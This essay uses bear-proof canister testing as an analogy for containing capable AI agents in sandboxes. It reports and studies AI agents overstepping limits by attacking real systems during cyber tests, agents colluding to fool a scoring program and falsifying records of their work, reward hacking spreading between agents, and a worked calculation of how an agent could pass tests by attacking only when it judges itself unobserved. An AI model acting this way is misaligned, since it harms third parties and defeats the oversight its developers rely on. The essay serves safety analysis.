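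## Where the comparison fails for capable agents

When a canister survives its hour with the bears, buyers infer that it will usually hold at a campsite too. That inference needs five premises:

1. *Equal effort*: the tester tries as hard as the real adversary will.
2. *Same attacks*: anything the adversary could do in use, the tester could also do in the test.
3. *Fixed ability*: the adversary gets no better between the test and use.
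4. *Separate adversaries*: each one acts by itself.
5. *Local breach*: a breach does limited damage in one place, and somebody can repair it.

If all five assumptions hold, the expected loss is N × q × L, where N is the number of visits by bears, q is the chance that a visit ends in a breach, and L is the cost of each breach. With 1,000 visits in a summer, a 2% chance of a breach and $50 of food in each canister, campers would lose about $1,000 worth of food. Equal effort, same attacks and fixed ability justify using a q measured in an enclosure. Separateness means that q doesn't rise when other bears make discoveries, and locality means that L stays at $50.

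Bears meet the assumptions only roughly, but well enough for the calculation to be useful. Capable AI agents can violate all of them, and changing one feature of the bear at a time makes it easier to see how.

### A bear that knows it is being tested

Captive bears probably try harder to open a canister than most wild bears do, and they have no reason to fail on purpose. But a bear that knew makers strengthen any canister it opens during a test would eat better in the long run if it failed the test and saved its best method for campsites.

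Testers could tell from the contact-time clock that this bear wasn't trying if it went to sleep, but not if it spent an hour gnawing at a corner it knew to be strong. More testing wouldn't help, because thirty hours of pretended effort are no better evidence than one.

AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which each one was. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 89% of the time. The weakest did so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. For each of the three companies with closed models in the study, the newest model did best.

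At 89%, an agent would still make many mistakes. Suppose that its ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, and that it attacks its sandbox whenever real use seems more likely than a test. It would wrongly attack in about 19% of tests, so 20 independent tests would almost certainly expose it.

A more cautious agent could attack only when it was nearly sure that nobody was testing it. If its threshold led it to attack in 1% of tests, it would still attack in about 28% of real cases, and 20 tests would have only an 18% chance of exposing it. So an agent doesn't have to recognise tests perfectly to pass them, as long as it can pass up most of its real opportunities to attack.

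That calculation concerns a hypothetical agent. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on the answer. They also point out that recognising a test could make a model behave better, because it is being watched, or worse, because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

A test in July 2026 appeared to produce a case of the second kind. The UK's AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved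 in the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. Each piece indicated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the model was on the real internet.

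After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 in place, it attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples.

A mistaken belief therefore doesn't seem to explain the attack, though the replays were also simulations and the model may have recognised them as such. A model's awareness that it is being tested is a poor reason for testers to dismiss its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has mentioned that its surroundings are simulated.

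Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Six of the seven models in that part of the investigation frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but the researchers think it may have done better partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulations too often for them to trust the outcome.

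Other evidence on how much it matters that models recognise tests is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem directly altered models' awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

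Anthropic's figures leave the same gap. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of which way this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

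An agent's effort in a test could therefore be lower than its effort in use, higher, or about the same. Testers have good reason to think that a bear's effort in a test is at least as high as its effort in use.

### A bear that has the drawings

The assumption that a test allows the same attacks as real use is doubtful even for bears. A bear at Snow Creek rolled canisters over a cliff, and a test enclosure has no cliff. Still, a bear has only its teeth, claws and weight to work with, and staff can watch it use all of them there.

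If a bear had the maker's drawings, it could find the thinnest weld and spend the whole hour there. An hour-long test with an ordinary bear would be a poor guide to how long the canister would last against that bear. Testers would need to give the test bear the drawings too, as UL gives its safe testers the blueprints. The drawings make the test unreliable only if the adversary has them and the tester doesn't.

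With an AI agent, the tester may not know what the agent knows. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. The agent stayed inside the sandbox, so this wasn't a breach, but anyone counting on it not to know where it was would have been wrong.

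The people who set up a test can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As a result, the people running the tests didn't recognise all the actions that could have real effects.

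Bear tests have no close equivalent to this, because staff at West Yellowstone could not accidentally leave an enclosure connected to a campground for months without noticing.

### A bear that improves between seasons

Individual bears improve a lot with practice, as Yellow-Yellow did, but next year's bears will have about the same jaws and paws as this year's. A certificate from 2005 can therefore still be some evidence that a container resists bears.

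Suppose that bears became twice as fast at opening canisters every four months. After two years they would be 64 times as fast. A canister that had lasted 20 hours on average would last less than 19 minutes, even if it were undamaged. The four-month figure is invented, but AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

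The clearest example comes from AISI's simulated company networks, which test how well models can attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the times and costs.

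| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Neither successful model had human help, and neither behaved like the imaginary repeater. They started without drawings and in effect made their own. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. None of the institute's earlier networks had produced this kind of behaviour.

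The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

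The results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a well-defended company whose staff were watching. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and conditions, they are much better evidence that the newer models are more capable, because an easy test can't by itself explain why one model always failed and its successors always succeeded.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". The institute had built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. If they misjudged how long it would last, an ordinary company probably can't reliably predict how long its own sandbox will hold.

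However, models don't improve equally at every skill. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security evaluation, the model scored 100% on finding and using software flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Some barriers may therefore last through several generations of models while others fail at the next release.

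IGBC certifies only the version of a container that the bears tested. A comparable certificate for a sandbox would also have to name the version of the adversary used in the test.

### Ten thousand bears that share what they learn

Wild bears share methods slowly, mostly from mother to cub. Suppose a food locker has three latches, each opened by a different trick, and an ordinary bear has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering any particular trick in a summer. A bear working alone must discover all three, a one in a billion chance. Even with 10,000 such bears, the chance that any of them opens the locker that summer is about one in 100,000.

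If every bear instantly learns what any other bear discovers, all 10,000 can open the locker once they have found the three tricks between them, even though no bear has become stronger or cleverer. The chance that they find all three is about 99.99%.

A test could easily miss this. Six test bears that shared everything would have only a 0.6% chance of finding a given trick, and practically no chance of finding all three. The locker would pass, but its certificate would not be useful evidence of how it would hold up against 10,000 bears.

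Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when it started tens of thousands of agents, including a highly persistent internal model, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let METR's investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning.

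OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

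METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. This was often because some of them ran experiments that might spoil their own score but would give the others information. Bears in a campground don't do that for each other. The agents also divided the work. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

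The agents put a great deal of effort into getting around a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. Because the agents shared information, their mistaken belief that the check existed spread as efficiently as their discoveries.

METR's account has gaps, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and their data left out a small part of the agents' activity. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them, though they say these readers were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done. But the main finding, that a test of one isolated agent would have shown nothing about a group of 700, doesn't depend on fine detail.

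Agents can also pick up rule-breaking from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty check. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

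Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop the spread. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The models didn't change during any of this, so a developer who tested each agent alone would have measured the 7% and had no warning of the 94%.

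These agents broke a written rule rather than getting through a barrier, and a teammate's example may have both shown them how to break it and made doing so seem acceptable. The spread was also limited, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

### A bear that lives in the container

A food canister can stay shut all night because nothing inside it needs to get out. If a bear were kept in a locker and given a job, such as sorting the campers' food and passing it out on request, the campers would have to open the lid many times a day so the bear could do its work. Welding the locker shut would hold the bear but prevent it from passing out any food.

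An AI agent in a sandbox is in the same position. It has to receive tasks and return results, and it often needs software from outside. The sandbox's designer can't solve this by making every wall thicker, because the most important opening is there on purpose. Thicker walls also don't control what leaves through that opening. If the agent writes a program and somebody runs it elsewhere, the program has left the sandbox without a breach.

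Keeping something in does have advantages over keeping something out. A developer chooses which model goes into the sandbox, while a park can't choose which bears visit a campground. The developer can also record every attempt, which would solve the worst problem with field reports on canisters, that parks rarely see the attacks that fail. However, the falsified records in the ExploitGym test show that such records aren't completely dependable.

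A breach by a capable agent can also have wider consequences. A bear that opens a canister gets one camper's food and learns where to find more, so the effects aren't entirely local, but the other canisters are as strong as before. Once an adversary escapes, its containment no longer protects anything outside. If even one escape could do irreversible harm, the keeper should care about the probability of at least one escape, which the repeated-tries formula gives.

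Suppose q is 1%. In 1,000 visits to canisters, campers would lose their food about ten times, which a park might tolerate. In 1,000 runs of an agent, at least one escape is practically certain. To keep the chance of any escape in those 1,000 runs to 1%, q would have to be about one in 100,000. By the reasoning used for the bear test, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs without an escape.

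The known incidents were mostly less serious than this. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and the institute has since changed how it runs such tests. But an incident can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of its four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad. Nobody can repair a breach before finding it, and some breaches can't be repaired even after they are found, as with the contest entry that OpenAI's model published.

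### What developers can do that rangers can't

Developers have far more power over an agent than a ranger has over a bear, and the comparison so far has understated that advantage.

Developers can erase an agent's memory and stop it. Unlike Yellow-Yellow, a released AI model normally doesn't learn from use, so a new run can begin with no trace of the last one and no more ability than the copy somebody tested. This restores fixed ability as long as the developer keeps the same model, tools and computing budget. The budget matters because AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when they can use more computing power. If nothing passes between runs, erasure also restores separateness.

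Vaid's experiments support this. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Erasure has to cover everything the agents have written. In the ExploitGym test, the agent that started the message board gave a newcomer with the same task a file of its research so far. Ending the first agent's run wouldn't have erased that file. Stopping a run can also halt an attack that is under way, but it can't bring back anything that has already left.

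Developers can also train an agent's dispositions. Deterrents did little to change the behaviour of Yosemite's bears, but a model with no inclination to escape never tests its containment. Training can change behaviour a lot. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

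If training could make an agent behave the same whether or not it thought it was being tested, we could again assume that it tries as hard in tests as in real use. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its document on how Claude should behave, which Cheema quotes. If agents didn't copy bad examples, their lack of separateness would also be much less dangerous.

Good behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it was better at refusing forbidden requests from users. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Developers also have to test whether the training worked, and an agent that recognises the test may pass because it knows it is being tested rather than because the training worked. AISI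 raised the same concern about its tests of whether Claude models would undermine safety research.

A third option is to use agents as testers. They don't get bored, and developers can give them the drawings and bring in more capable agents as they become available. AISI has already used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 30 attempts on a network would total about $5,000, compared with roughly $28,000 for 30 bear tests of one canister.

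This largely restores the premise that test and use allow the same attacks. It also restores the premise that ability is fixed, if the developer repeats the test with every new model before putting anything as capable in the sandbox. Teams of agent testers could also check what a group can do, though a small team might miss what a large one would find.

But the tester may not have done the job properly. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check the tester's work. A tester's failures are also weak evidence about its successor. If AISI had certified its hardest network based on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the certificate would have given no assurance against the next two models.

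The bear is still a good model for the many agents that are not very capable. A cheap agent that sorts invoices may never work out how its sandbox is built, and GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress against a network that its successors always took over. The ability of such agents stays fixed if the developer doesn't replace them, testers with more skill than the agents can cover the attacks they are likely to find, and the agents probably can't do much harm if they do get out.

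Even the weakest models in Li and colleagues' study could often recognise a test, so they may not put the same effort into a test as into real use. Weaker agents also keep improving. AISI found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A barrier that only works against weak agents may therefore need replacing within a year.

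### Barriers that hold even when the adversary understands them

Understanding a container helps an adversary only if it reveals something the adversary can use, and it doesn't remove physical limits. A bear gains nothing from understanding IGBC's hooded latch, and a computer with no network hardware can't send a message over a network, however clever the program running on it.

Some limits are mathematical. Suppose a bank wants to send the PIN 4071 secretly and has shared four random digits, 5829, with the recipient. It adds each digit of the PIN to the matching random digit, drops any tens, and sends 9890. Someone who intercepts 9890 learns nothing about the PIN, because each of the 10,000 possible PINs would produce that number with a different set of random digits, and every set is equally likely. Even if they know the method perfectly, they have only a one in 10,000 chance of guessing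 the PIN. This holds only if the shared digits are truly random, stay secret and are never used again.

Most encryption uses shorter keys and gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Trying half of all 128-bit keys at a trillion a second would take about five billion billion years. But nobody has proved that the common methods have no shortcut, so a better understanding of them might help an attacker.

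Other barriers, such as the combination lock with its combination printed beside it, work only because the adversary doesn't know something. Telling an agent that it has no internet access when it does is a barrier of this kind. A good test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the barrier would still hold if the adversary had a full and accurate description of it. Cryptographers have designed to that standard since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key.

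A limit protects only what it covers. The criminal who altered his bank card never had to break its encryption, and the models got into AISI's hardest network even though it used encryption too. A capable agent will look for where the limit stops, or where someone meant to install it but made a mistake. AISI therefore now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

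Restricting an agent's answers can also put a mathematical limit on how much information it sends out through them. An agent that may answer only yes or no to 20 questions can convey at most 20 bits through its answers, however capable it is. That is enough to pick one of about a million messages. This limit could suit an agent that checks whether proofs are correct, but an agent that writes software has to send out the whole program, and even a one-megabyte program is eight million bits.
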